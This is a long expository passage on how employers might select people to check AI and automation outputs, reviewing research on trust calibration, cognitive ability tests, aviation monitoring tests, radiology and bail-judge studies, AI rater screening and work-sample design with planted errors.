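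An employer could test whether trust follows evidence by giving candidates two batches of similar outputs and changing the error rate between them without saying so. Candidates should have the source documents so that they can find the errors. The test shouldn't provide feedback if the real job doesn't. Jones and colleagues' participants had nothing to check the adviser against, so without feedback they had little evidence of its accuracy. Candidates who choose not to open the sources would have similarly little evidence about the outputs.

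The formula for the best threshold, c = ln(R / K) / d′, shows how far a candidate should adjust. If R, the number of right outputs for each wrong one, changes from R₁ to R₂, the best threshold falls by

ln(R₁ / R₂) / d′

The size of the adjustment doesn't depend on K, the relative cost of a missed error, so the employer can judge it without knowing K. If the error rate rises from 5% to 30%, R falls from 19 to about 2.3, and a candidate with a d′ of 2 should lower c by about 1.05. If a missed error is five times as costly as a false alarm, the candidate would go from rejecting 63% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones to rejecting 92% and 27%. A candidate whose threshold doesn't change is like most of the physicians in the heart-sound trial, who did not mention that their AI had got worse.

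Applicants would find this harder to fake than a questionnaire. Anyone who guesses that the employer wants sceptics can tick the sceptical answers on a questionnaire. They can also reject a lot of outputs throughout the test, but indiscriminate rejection doesn't raise d′ or produce a change between the batches.

But the test needs many outputs. With 200 in each batch, the standard error of the change in c is about 0.25 for this candidate, which is small enough to distinguish a full adjustment from none but too large to rank candidates who adjust by 0.8 and 1.1. All 400 outputs would take a little over two hours at 20 seconds each, or 13 hours at two minutes each. Existing staff could fit in 13 hours over several weeks, but applicants could not.

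A questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking might predict this adjustment better than one on trust, because it measures willingness to change one's mind. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, with 526 people, those who accepted the planted errors scored significantly lower on actively open-minded thinking but not on need for cognition. However, the researchers classified people only by their responses to two planted errors, so the classification can't separate open-minded reviewers from those who reject everything.

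It is also unclear whether adjusting well to one system predicts adjusting well to the next. Swaroop and colleagues expect over-reliance to depend on the task, and perhaps on how willing the person is to engage with it that day. An employer should therefore test candidates on outputs like those in the job, preferably on more than one day, before treating a good result as a lasting trait.

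## Fluid intelligence, working memory and attention control as predictors

Applicants can falsely claim on a questionnaire that they love hard problems or distrust AI, but they can't fake a high score on a supervised ability test. Ability tests also have a long record in hiring. *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020) cites meta-analyses in which general mental ability correlates at 0.40 or more with job performance after statistical corrections. But job performance covers much more than catching a machine's errors, so we need separate evidence that the tests predict good oversight.

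### What the tests ask people to do

Grids of shapes with one cell missing are a typical test of fluid intelligence. Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep in mind while doing something else. In operation span, a common test of it, the test-taker solves a simple sum, sees a letter, solves another sum, sees another letter, and finally recalls the letters in order. Leidheiser (2016), in *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency*, gave people sets of three to seven letters and awarded one point per letter, but only for perfectly recalled sets. Out of a maximum of 75, students averaged 38 and adults aged about 70 averaged 23.

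Attention control is the ability to keep attention on what the current goal needs and away from distraction. In the classic Stroop task, the test-taker sees a word such as RED in blue ink and names the ink colour. Researchers usually subtract the average response time for matching words from the average for conflicting words. Unfortunately, this difference can be unreliable even when both averages are reliable. If the two averages have the same spread and the same reliability, r, and correlate at s with each other, the reliability of the difference is

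(r − s) / (1 − s)

With r = 0.9 and s = 0.8, the reliability is only 0.5, because the subtraction removes most of the consistent differences between people, such as their general speed, and keeps the noise from both averages.

Newer tests avoid the subtraction. In Stroop Squared, the test-taker might see the word RED printed in blue and have to pick the answer that reads "BLUE", ignoring the colours the answers are printed in. The score is the number of right answers given in 90 seconds minus the number of wrong ones. *Knowledge, attention, and psychomotor ability* (Mashburn, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2024) reports reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.85 online and 0.94 to 0.97 in a laboratory for this test and two similar ones, each of which takes about three minutes including practice.

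Many automation researchers instead ask people how well they focus. Brady and colleagues found that a questionnaire of this kind was the most common measure of attention control in the work they reviewed. An employer who reads that attention control predicts good monitoring should check whether the researchers tested it or asked about it.

### The dispute over attention control

People who do well on working memory tests also tend to do well on tests of fluid intelligence. The psychologist Randall Engle and his colleagues at Georgia Tech think that attention control explains most of this link. Lee and Engle (2026) argue in *Beyond Working Memory Capacity* that working memory tests mainly require people to keep information in mind despite interference, while reasoning tests mainly require them to drop ideas that have stopped working. A reviewer would need to keep the source document in mind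 while reading the AI's summary of it, and to drop the AI's interpretation when it no longer fits the facts.

If attention control fully explains the link between working memory and fluid intelligence, the two should be unrelated among people with equal attention control. Lee and Engle cite a 2021 study in which the link disappeared after researchers adjusted for attention control. In a 2023 study they also cite, the correlation only fell from 0.63 to 0.40. The two abilities still shared 16% of their variance, down from 40%, so something else must have linked them too.

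Oberauer argues in *The Meaning of Attention Control* that the concept is too vague to explain intelligence. Researchers sometimes treat attention as what a person controls and sometimes as what does the controlling. He defines attention control as the ability to prioritise the mental representations that matter for one's current goal, and thinks existing tests measure it imperfectly. According to the Psychonomic Society's *How attentional control got too much attention*, Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer (2025) reanalysed data from several attention tasks and found no single ability behind the scores, even after allowing for measurement error and for some people preferring speed to accuracy.

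Mashburn and colleagues' three tests correlated with one another at 0.52 to 0.56, but all three require fast choices under the same scoring rule, so part of that correlation may come from the shared format. The dispute is therefore still open, but employers can choose a test without settling it, by finding which one best predicts the errors that people catch. Because the abilities overlap, using all three tests would probably add little to using one.

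Oberauer distinguishes attention control from self-control. Under his definition, a reviewer who decides to approve the last 20 summaries unread and go home has not failed at attention control, because the reviewer's attention is serving the current goal. Even a perfect test of attention control would therefore not detect this behavior.

### Solving the task or continuing to check

Cognitive ability could help overseers in two ways. More able people may solve the task themselves and notice when the AI's answer differs from theirs, which could explain why fluid intelligence predicted resistance to faulty advice in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. They may also have enough mental capacity left to keep checking the AI while busy with other work. The difference matters to employers because testing candidates on the task itself would show whether they can solve it, while a lighter workload might help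 people who stop checking when busy.

| Observation | If able people solve the task | If able people keep checking |
|---|---|---|
| Compare people who are equally accurate without the AI | Their advantage in catching errors disappears | Their advantage remains |
| Record how often people look at the evidence | They needn't look more often | They look more often |
| Remove the time limit and all other work | Their advantage remains | Their advantage shrinks |

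An experiment on genes comes closest to making the first two comparisons. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) examines the DBH gene, which affects how much dopamine the brain converts into norepinephrine. Both chemical messengers influence working memory. From 795 people whose genes they had tested, the researchers chose 50 with variants linked to low DBH enzyme activity and 50 with variants linked to high activity.

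Participants looked at a map of military units and had ten seconds to choose the most dangerous enemy and the right unit to engage it. They did 50 trials alone, 50 with an aid that was always correct and 200 with an aid that was correct 80% of the time. An "Information" button showed the distances on which the aid based its recommendation.

| Correct decisions | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
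|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| With the 80% aid, when it was right | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| With the 80% aid, when it was wrong | 86.5% | 75.4% |

The groups were about equally accurate without the aid, so skill at the task can't easily explain the 11-point gap when the aid was wrong. On those trials, the low-activity group also pressed the button more than twice as often as the other group, but both groups pressed it equally rarely when the aid was right. Since nobody could know in advance which recommendations were wrong, the low-activity group had probably noticed something odd on the map and then pressed the button to confirm it. They may therefore have been better at noticing trouble rather than more diligent about checking.

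Parasuraman and colleagues had no working memory scores for these participants, so they couldn't test whether working memory produced the difference. They also compared two genetic extremes, which exaggerates how well the gene would rank people in general. Among the 100 participants, genetic group correlated at about 0.35 with accuracy when the advice was wrong. If those 100 were the only people in the larger sample of 795 with these genetic combinations, and everyone else scored halfway between the two groups, the correlation across the whole sample would be about 0.13.

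The researchers asked for a replication, preferably in a larger sample, before anyone used the result to select people. Their caution is sensible because, as they note, meta-analyses found only weak and inconsistent links between another dopamine gene, COMT, and similar mental abilities. Even if genetic screening faced no legal barriers, an employer would learn far more by watching how applicants respond to wrong advice.

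### Working memory and faulty aids

In a 2010 study that Leidheiser describes, de Visser, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people with greater working memory capacity did better in a simulation with automated drones. Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin later compared aids that did more or less of the work. According to *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust*, from the Clemson University psychology laboratory catlab, more extensive help improved performance when the aid was right and worsened it when the aid was wrong, especially for people with lower working memory. These people also trusted the automation more. Weaker working memory makes the task harder to solve and leaves less capacity for checking, and either effect could produce these results.

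Leidheiser, also at Clemson, tested whether working memory predicts complacency. He asked 40 students and 42 older adults to find the closest pair of friendly and enemy units on a map while watching for a call sign. An aid listed the distances between units but was wrong on 20% of trials. One version showed all nine possible pairs, and the other ranked the best three. With the ranked version, students chose correctly on 80% of trials when the aid was right and 44% when it was wrong. The older adults scored 73% and 44%.

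Each person's complacency score combined how much their accuracy and speed differed between trials where the aid was right and trials where it was wrong. After Leidheiser adjusted for age, working memory explained only another 1.3% of the variation in this score, which was not statistically significant. People with better working memory looked slightly more complacent rather than less (correlation 0.11, 95% confidence interval about −0.11 to 0.33). That makes a large protective effect unlikely, at least on this measure. But people took almost exactly as long when the aid was wrong as when it was right, so the speed half of the score may be mostly noise.

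Among the older adults, working memory predicted overall accuracy. It explained 18% of the variation with the full list and 11% with the ranked list (correlations of about 0.43 and 0.34). Because the aid was right on most of those trials, this is better evidence that working memory helps people do the task than that it helps them catch the aid's errors. Among the students, working memory did not significantly predict any outcome.

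Textor, Pak and colleagues (2026), as summarised by catlab, compared working memory with attention control. Participants took ability tests and then did a targeting task alone, with an aid that organised information, or with one that recommended decisions. Attention control predicted performance in all three conditions. The decision aid made up for weaker working memory only when it was reliable. This may help explain why working memory predicts performance in some automation studies and not others, because its importance depends on how much a reliable aid reduces what people have to remember. Attention control looks like the safer choice for a selection test, although the task was narrow and the performance measure again covered more than catching the aid's mistakes.

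In Jipp's *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, 85 people monitored automated aircraft functions and reacted more slowly to a second failure than to the first. Those with better working memory and sustained attention reacted faster, and their advantage was small at the first failure and larger at the second. If reviewers of AI text also slow down after finding one error, a test with one planted error per document would miss some of the differences between them. An employer could plant two errors close together, although Jipp measured reaction times and not whether people overlooked failures altogether.

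Ability may also affect how readily people regain trust in a system after it fails. In another experiment from catlab, Ku, McLaughlin and colleagues had 111 people do arithmetic while monitoring a memory aid whose reliability fell from 100% to 65% and then returned to 100%. Trust fell about equally at all levels of ability, and there was no sign that people with higher ability recognised the fault sooner. But trust recovered more among people with higher working memory and fluid intelligence. They may therefore be less likely to keep rejecting good outputs after a supplier has fixed a fault.

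### Six successful predictors out of 28

Anyone who tries many tests on a few people will find some that seem to work. *An Exploratory Investigation of Various Assessment Instruments* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1980) is an example. The US Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know who could stay alert in front of automated radar. Forty-five people watched a simulated display for two hours and pressed a button whenever an aircraft's altitude went outside set limits. The study included 28 possible predictors, among them personality scales, ratings of boredom, heart rate, and tests of reaction and visual search.

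Almost half of the participants missed nothing, so Thackray and Touchstone couldn't rank them by number of misses. Instead, they measured how much each person slowed down between the first and last half-hour, then compared the ten who slowed most with the ten who slowed least. The two groups differed on six of the 28 predictors.

The researchers counted any difference with a p-value below 0.10, so a worthless predictor had a one in ten chance of passing. With 28 worthless predictors, the expected number of passes is 28 × 0.10, or 2.8. If the tests are independent, the chance of six or more is

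1 − Σ C(28, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁸⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to 5

where C(28, k) is the number of ways to choose k predictors from 28. This comes to about 5.5%, so six passes would be unusual but not remarkable.

Thackray and Touchstone also compared the ten people who were slowest overall with the ten who were fastest. This time only two predictors passed, fewer than chance alone would be expected to produce. Together, the two comparisons gave eight passes in 56 tests, where chance predicts 5.6, and worthless predictors would do at least that well about 19% of the time. At the more usual threshold of 0.05, three of the 56 tests pass, and chance predicts 2.8. (The tests weren't fully independent, so these probabilities are approximate.)

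Comparing extremes also made the six predictors look stronger than they were. Among all 45 people, each predictor's correlation with slowing down was between 0.14 and 0.27 in size. The researchers thought the result for one predictor, a taste for new experiences, was probably a fluke, because an earlier study had found a slight link in the opposite direction.

The most believable predictor was a search test in which people looked for a single letter I in a grid of Ts. The number of targets they missed differed between the groups in both comparisons, and correlated at 0.36 with slower detection on the radar task. A similar test was among the best of 67 predictors in an earlier study of 478 people that Thackray and Touchstone cite, and success in a separate sample is much better evidence than one low p-value. The search test also resembled the radar task more closely than the personality scales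 did.

An employer that tries out tests on its own reviewers faces the same problem. If it tries ten useless tests at the 0.05 threshold, the chance that at least one will look useful is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. It should check any test that looks useful on a new group of reviewers before using it to hire.

### Attention tests against standard personnel tests

Mashburn and colleagues compared attention tests with practice versions of two tests that employers already use. The Wonderlic is a 12-minute test of general knowledge and reasoning, and the Armed Forces Qualification Test covers vocabulary, reading and mathematics. In their first study, 474 online participants did a simulated job with four tasks at once. They had to remember letters, add numbers, reset a fuel gauge before it reached empty and click on any square that rotated.

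The Wonderlic correlated at 0.35 with performance in the simulation, and the armed forces test at 0.39. The published correlations imply that an equally weighted total of the three attention tests would correlate at about 0.56. Those tests take about nine minutes, while the armed forces test took up to 67. Mashburn and colleagues report 0.74 for attention control, but they used a statistical model that removes measurement error. An employer has only the actual scores, so 0.56 is the fairer guide. In the same model, neither the Wonderlic nor the armed forces test improved the prediction once attention control was included.

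Online participants could have looked up vocabulary and mathematics answers, which would have made the standard tests less valid. The second study avoided this by testing 321 people in a laboratory with three other simulations. This time the armed forces test did add to the prediction, as did tests of processing speed. The attention tests had an average correlation of 0.43 with performance, almost the same as the speed tests (0.42) and well above the working memory tests (0.25). The attention tests may therefore be useful partly because they measure speed.

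These results matter most for overseers who watch several screens at once. But the simulations had no AI or other aid that could give a wrong answer, so nobody could over-rely on one. They rewarded quick responses, and someone who can keep four tasks going could still approve a false diagnosis. Mashburn and colleagues also chose simulations that required no occupational knowledge, so that experience wouldn't give anyone an advantage.

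Tests on navy trainees suggest how well these abilities predict results in real training. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (also summarised by catlab) measured the share of variation in training results that each test explained and the others didn't. For student air traffic controllers, attention control accounted for 9.1% of the variation in academic performance, equivalent to a correlation of 0.30, and the armed forces test for 5.2% (0.23). For student flight officers, attention control accounted for 11.8% of the variation in performance on a preflight course (0.34) but 4.3% of the variation in flight performance (0.21). For student pilots, the gain from adding the ability tests was small and not significant. The samples were small, and combining several tests in a small sample tends to inflate the result.

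### Reviewing AI text, code and diagnoses

In the targeting experiments, participants learned the rules in a few minutes and could find every error by looking at the map. A reviewer without medical training could study a discharge summary for an hour and still not see that a dose is dangerous. Both ways that ability might help depend on the reviewer knowing enough about the subject to recognize an error.

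Ability helps people acquire knowledge, so the two are correlated, and an ability test may add little for an employer who already tests knowledge. Suppose, using invented figures, that catching errors correlates 0.5 with subject knowledge and 0.3 with ability, and that knowledge and ability correlate 0.4 with each other. Adding an ability test to the knowledge test would raise the correlation with catching errors from 0.50 to only about 0.51. If knowledge and ability were unrelated, it would rise to 0.58.

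Applicants for specialist posts have passed years of exams, so they probably vary less in ability than the general population. This narrower range would weaken the correlation between their ability test scores and how well they catch errors.

People's sense of what they know also affects how they use AI. Pak, McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), again at catlab, gave 398 undergraduates 30 quiz questions and let them answer alone, consult a chatbot, or hand the question over and take an AI's answer. Those with higher fluid intelligence consulted the chatbot more often but handed questions over less often. Stable differences between students explained 41% of the variation in consulting and 48% in handing over. The rest came from the same student choosing differently on different questions, and students mostly sought help where they felt they knew little. Even a perfect measure of someone's general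 tendency would therefore leave about half of this behaviour unexplained.

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) doubt that older findings about automation carry over to generative AI. They argue that the classic effects came from studies of trained operators in narrow fields, whereas chatbots gather and analyse information, choose an answer and write it out for untrained people on any subject. Nobody has yet shown whether the effects become weaker, stronger or different under those conditions.

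A short attention test is therefore worth trying for people who must watch several live systems or approve an agent's actions while doing other work. Even for them, a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 with overall performance is more realistic than the 0.56 from the simulation, and the correlation with errors caught could be lower. For people who review contracts, code or diagnoses one at a time and have enough time to read them, none of these studies shows that an ability test would improve on a good test of the subject. Fluid intelligence is more likely to help when the material is new to every applicant.

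## Work samples, track records and professional experience

An employer can give applicants a sample of the job and hire those who do it best, instead of measuring their traits. Someone who catches the errors planted in a batch of discharge summaries has enough knowledge, attention and willingness to check, and the employer needn't know which of these mattered most. A track record provides the same kind of evidence over a longer period, if someone has recorded the person's results. Both take more work than reading a CV, so many employers rely on professional titles and years of experience.

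Aviation offers the fullest precedent for selecting people to supervise automation. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tests applicants for air traffic controller training at DFS, Germany's air navigation service, and for pilot training at Lufthansa. In the late 2000s, its psychologists began to work out how to select people for jobs that would involve less time directing aircraft and more time monitoring automation that does so.

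### DLR's test of monitoring

DLR's AVIATOR 2030 project began with workshops in which experienced pilots and air traffic controllers described how they expected to work in future. *Future Ability Requirements for Human Operators in Aviation* (Hasse, Bruder and colleagues, 2009) reports that the main challenges they expected were monitoring and teamwork in highly automated workplaces. DLR then linked a controller's simulator to a pilot's and had pilots and controllers try "free flight", in which pilots keep their own distance from other aircraft.

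Afterwards the participants rated how much of each ability the work required. Eißfeldt, Heintz and Schulze Kissing (2011) report in *Selection Requirements to Work in Future ATM Systems* that time sharing, or switching between tasks, ranked tenth for free flight, although controllers had ranked it first in all earlier studies. The standard questionnaire for rating jobs had no suitable item on watching automation, so the researchers wrote one for "operational monitoring", which they defined as following information from automated systems without needing to act, while staying ready to take over. These ratings are opinions about a simulated future, and the researchers note that operational experts sometimes overestimate or underestimate how much new systems will change the job.

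The psychologists next specified what a good monitor should look at, and when, in a model with four phases. The person builds a picture of the situation (orientation), looks where the system is about to act (anticipation), watches it act (detection) and confirms that the action is complete (recheck). DLR hires people with no training, so it needed a test that novices could take and couldn't simply look for experts' habits.

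Hasse, Grasshoff and Bruder (2012), in *How to Measure Monitoring Performance of Pilots and Air Traffic Controllers*, tried the model on 90 applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes watching a program direct traffic between two airports and keep the number of aircraft in each area close to a target, then took over for another five. An eye tracker recorded how much the applicant looked at the areas that mattered in each phase. Applicants who looked at these areas more frequently tended to keep the traffic closer to its targets afterwards, with a correlation of 0.21 over the whole watching period and 0.30 for the detection phases. The correlation for time spent looking during orientation was 0.33.

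These correlations explain between 4% and 11% of the variation in manual control. They are also weak evidence about catching errors, because the automation in this experiment never failed. Good monitors may have learned the simulation's rules better by watching it.

*Identifying Operators Monitoring Appropriately*, by Grasshoff, Hasse and colleagues, also reports that the easiest of the simulation's four versions was too easy and the hardest too hard, so only the middle two separated the applicants well.

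*Towards a model of human monitoring performance*, by Bruder, Hasse and Grasshoff, also used the 90 applicants' scores on DLR's ordinary tests to check whether those tests already measured monitoring. Scores on two tests of attention and concentration had correlations of 0.25 to 0.54 with good monitoring, and scores on two memory tests had correlations of 0.18 to 0.27. The memory correlations were not statistically significant. With 90 people, a correlation of 0.27 normally would be, so this comparison probably included fewer and is only weak evidence that memory matters less than attention.

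The thirty best and thirty worst monitors did not differ in their attitudes to technology, such as trust and scepticism, although DLR's psychologists had predicted that good monitors would be less prone to complacency. The best were more conscientious and less comfortable with ambiguity. Bruder and colleagues concluded that monitoring should be tested separately.

### Catching failures

DLR then turned the simulation into the Monitoring Test, or MonT, in which the automation sometimes fails and the person has to report it. In *What the eyes reveal* (Bruder and Hasse, 2020), 101 people took part, and their eye movements correctly predicted about 75.6% of detections. When people caught a failure, they had looked at the relevant information more often and more intensively, especially just before and during it. Hasse and Bruder add in *Eye movement indicators for successful failure detection*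 that the most informative measure depended on the moment. The measures included the number of looks, their length and how soon the first one came.

Eye tracking doesn't yet give an employer a way to rank people. Looking at a part while it fails is close to noticing the failure, so using one to predict the other is partly circular. An employer needs to know whether someone's eye movements today predict the failures they will catch next month, and counting the failures they catch in a test is a cheaper way to predict that. Eye tracking might still help where failures are very rare, because it yields data even while nothing is going wrong.

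Monitoring also improves with experience. Bruder and Hasse (2019), in *Differences between experts and novices in the monitoring of automated systems*, found that 21 experienced pilots and controllers distributed their attention more efficiently than 33 applicants. Barzantny (2024), in *Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, gave an adapted MonT to people with no air traffic experience. The 60 participants in her first study got better at detecting failures, mostly near the beginning. A single short test could therefore favour applicants who get used to the screen quickly over those who would be better after an hour. When 19 people repeated the test about four months later, their performance had hardly changed, but the group was too small to show whether individuals keep their rank.

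### What DLR's selection process predicted

*Validating ATCO Selection and Training* (Seemüller, Hasse and colleagues, 2024) followed 603 people whom DLR had recommended for air traffic controller training. Applicants first took 11 cognitive tests of memory, attention, processing speed and spatial ability. Those who passed took two work samples. In one, they guided aircraft through a simplified radar display while solving tasks they heard, and an examiner gave them feedback as a training coach would. In the other, they sorted and updated flight information while doing four kinds of task at once. A controller and a psychologist decided who went on to the team exercises, an English exam and an interview.

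The table shows whether better results at each stage went with better results in training.

| Selection stage | Classroom and simulator training | Training on live traffic | Passing the whole course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tests | Yes | No | No |
| Work samples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Team exercises | No | No | No |
| Interview | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The work samples predicted performance with real aircraft, while the cognitive tests predicted performance only in the earlier, theory-heavy stage of training. This is good evidence for testing people on something close to the job. However, the comparison is slightly biased against the cognitive tests because everyone in the study had already passed them, which narrows the range of scores. DLR recommended only 6% of a larger group of 13,133 applicants. Some of the interview's predictive success comes from the work samples, because the interviewers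 knew each applicant's results. The public report shows which links were significant and systematic but gives no correlations, so employers can't tell how much the work samples added.

None of these stages tests whether an applicant notices that automation has failed. The cognitive tests cover vigilance, but the selection process that Seemüller and colleagues describe includes neither MonT nor eye tracking. DLR's *Air Traffic Control (ATC)*, a page about the group's current work, still presents the use of eye tracking in selection as an aim. So the monitoring test still seems to be a research tool, about 15 years after the job analysis that called for it.

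Validation on this scale is slow. The 603 trainees applied between 2008 and 2013, and the last of them finished training in 2018. Within a few months, an employer whose staff review AI text could compare their test scores with the errors they catch. That speed is useful because the AI may change in the same period.

### Can credentials replace a test?

Radiology provides the largest test of whether professional experience shows who works well with AI. In a 2024 study, 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI that estimated the probability of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung. The researchers measured how far each radiologist's estimate was from the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The AI's effect on these averages ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better.

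When the researchers split the radiologists by their actual gain, the better half improved by 0.47 points and the other half got worse by 0.36. They then used years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools to predict the gain. The half predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, compared with 0.09 for the other half. These credentials did not help identify who would gain more, but the result is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.47 to 0.43, so credentials could still capture up to about half of the 0.83-point gap that perfect prediction would give.

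Accuracy without AI didn't reliably predict who gained from AI either, but it did predict who was most accurate with it. Radiologists in the band with the smallest errors when working alone had an average error of about 8 points with AI, compared with about 15 in the band with the largest. An unaided test of the subject is therefore useful when a hospital is hiring someone to work with the AI and should care about final accuracy. It is less useful for deciding whom to give the AI to, because that decision should depend on the gain.

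Such a test isn't enough by itself, because overall accuracy depends mostly on cases where the AI is roughly right. When the AI's estimate was more than 80 points off, radiologists' errors were about 17 points larger than when they worked without AI. The researchers recommend measuring how each radiologist responds to AI in a realistic simulation, which amounts to a work sample.

Experience looks more valuable in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which directly tests the effect of wrong advice. The researchers gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists classified 45.5% of mammograms correctly, compared with 19.8% for the inexperienced ones. But the very experienced group was small, and wrong advice still often misled its members, who classified about 82% correctly when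 the suggestion was right.

More recent evidence gives employers little reason to rely on qualifications. In Goulas and colleagues' 2026 marking experiment, a postgraduate degree did not protect teachers from the effect of the AI label. Among the trainee controllers in Germany, those with better school grades did better, but advanced courses in maths or physics, previous study and apprenticeships made no difference. Trainees who had dropped out of an earlier course even did better on live traffic.

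Credentials still make sense as an entry requirement where the work needs specialist knowledge or the law requires a licence. But employers can't use them to predict which qualified applicants will notice an error such as a wrong dose.

### Ranking people by past judgments

Bail judges in many American courts see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant before trial, and can override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines which judges improve on the algorithm in one large mid-Atlantic city. A strict judge releases fewer people, so fewer released defendants miss court or commit new crimes, regardless of the judge's skill. The paper therefore compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which separates skill from strictness much as signal detection theory does. Nobody can observe what detained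 defendants would have done if released, so the paper estimates this from similar defendants whom other judges released. The estimate relies on cases being assigned to judges almost at random.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest beat it. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

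An employer would have struggled to pick out that 10% from their CVs. These judges had about as many years of experience as the others and similar demographics and political affiliations, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Counting overrides wouldn't have identified them either, because skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Less skilled judges were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. In a survey, they also gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while skilled judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and money.

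These figures describe records the judges had already built up, but an employer also needs to know whether a good record lasts. Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence on that. Participants give probabilities for future events, such as whether a government will fall by a certain date, and the organisers score them once the answer is known. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) used two seasons of a geopolitical tournament to compare past accuracy with psychological tests taken beforehand as predictors of later accuracy. Intelligence consistently predicted accuracy, and the tests were useful while forecasters had little history. As results accumulated, past accuracy became the better predictor.

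An employer could follow the same sequence, using a test to hire people and then giving increasing weight to their record. Most overseers' decisions are harder to score than forecasts, because every forecasting question eventually gets an answer, whereas a false citation that a reviewer approves may never be discovered. The employer therefore has to create a record by planting errors in normal work or having a second expert recheck a random sample of approved outputs without seeing the first decision. It should also assign work at random, because otherwise the reviewers who get the hardest files will look the worst.

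Records of different lengths need an adjustment for luck. If m is the average detection rate of all reviewers and x is one person's rate, a better estimate of that person's true rate is

m + w(x − m), where w = V / (V + N)

A reviewer's true rate of catching errors can be estimated as w × (the reviewer's score) + (1 − w) × (the average for all reviewers). Here w = V / (V + N), where V is the variance of true rates among reviewers and N is the variance that chance adds to one person's score. Suppose true rates average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Then w is about 0.55 for someone tested on 10 errors and 0.92 for someone tested on 100. A reviewer who caught 9 out of 10 gets an estimate of 0.81, and one who caught 85 out of 100 gets 0.84, so the second should rank higher despite the lower raw score.

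Chance can also make a change of tools look successful. When the radiology researchers used the same cases to measure both unaided skill and the gain from AI, the weakest radiologists seemed to benefit most. When they used separate cases for each measure, the pattern was no longer significant. An employer who gives extra help to last month's worst reviewers will see some improvement even if the help is useless.

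### How AI developers screen raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an early example of using work samples to hire people who judge AI outputs. It describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked several AI answers to the same request and wrote their own answers to delicate requests. They also said which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive material for. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers on the flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the writing.

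This procedure selects people who share the researchers' judgment, which is what OpenAI needed but isn't the same as catching errors. Its benefit is also unclear, because contractors who passed the screening agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while a separate group from the same suppliers, who weren't screened, agreed about 77% of the time.

By 2025 OpenAI was using specialists for work that general contractors couldn't judge. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI on professional tasks from 44 occupations, it recruited people with at least four years' experience in their field and an average of 14. They had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz after training. This selection process relied more on credentials than the 2022 procedure did. Experts from the relevant occupation then compared AI and human work without knowing which was which,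 and agreed with one another 71% of the time. Neither paper reports whether people who did better in the screening later judged outputs more accurately, so an employer who copies either method would need to check that itself.

### Designing a work sample

For example, a hospital that needs people to check AI-written discharge summaries against patients' records could give each applicant a mixture of 90 summaries. At two minutes each, these would take three hours, plus breaks.

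| Type of summary | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct and ordinary | 45 |
| Correct, but with something unusual that the record confirms | 15 |
| Contains an invented or altered detail | 10 |
| Leaves out something important | 10 |
| Contains an error that only clinical knowledge reveals | 10 |

The unusual but correct summaries identify applicants who reject anything odd. A third of the summaries contain errors so that the test can be short, which means the results can rank applicants but not predict how many errors they will catch at work. As many of the errors as possible should be ones the system has actually made. If software already checks the summaries before a person sees them, the hospital should also run it on the test items and drop the errors it finds.

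Applicants should work at the pace of the job, with its usual interruptions. Participants in Foroughi and colleagues' 2019 experiment detected failures less well under a high workload, so a leisurely test could overrate people who struggle when busy. The early practice gains that Barzantny found suggest starting with ten or so unscored summaries. The hospital should also try the test on current staff and remove items that everyone or nobody gets right, to avoid the problem that DLR had with its easiest and hardest simulations.

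Applicants should know that an AI wrote the summaries and that some contain errors, but not how many or what kinds. Applicants talk to one another, so the hospital needs a bank of perhaps 200 items and should draw a different set each time. It should also supervise the test, since someone at home could paste each summary into a chatbot. If reviewers will have a chatbot on the job, they should have the same one during the test.

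The applicant should get credit for finding an error only if they mark it and say what is wrong. The hospital can then calculate sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) from the rejections, and score the corrections separately.

Even an imperfect test of this kind could predict job performance better than the questionnaires do. Suppose people's true detection rates in the test and in the job correlate at 0.6, a figure invented for illustration. With 30 errors in the test and the same spread of ability as before, test scores would correlate at about 0.53 with true detection rates in the job. In Pitts and colleagues' larger study, need for cognition correlated at 0.04 with appropriate reliance.

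### Where work samples fall short

The time needed to build a large test is hard for a small employer to justify. If writing an item and having a second expert check it takes 45 minutes, a bank of 200 items takes 150 hours. That is 30 hours per hire for an employer hiring five people and an hour and a half per hire for one hiring a hundred. An employer with one post to fill might do better to give a shorter test and plant errors during a probation period.

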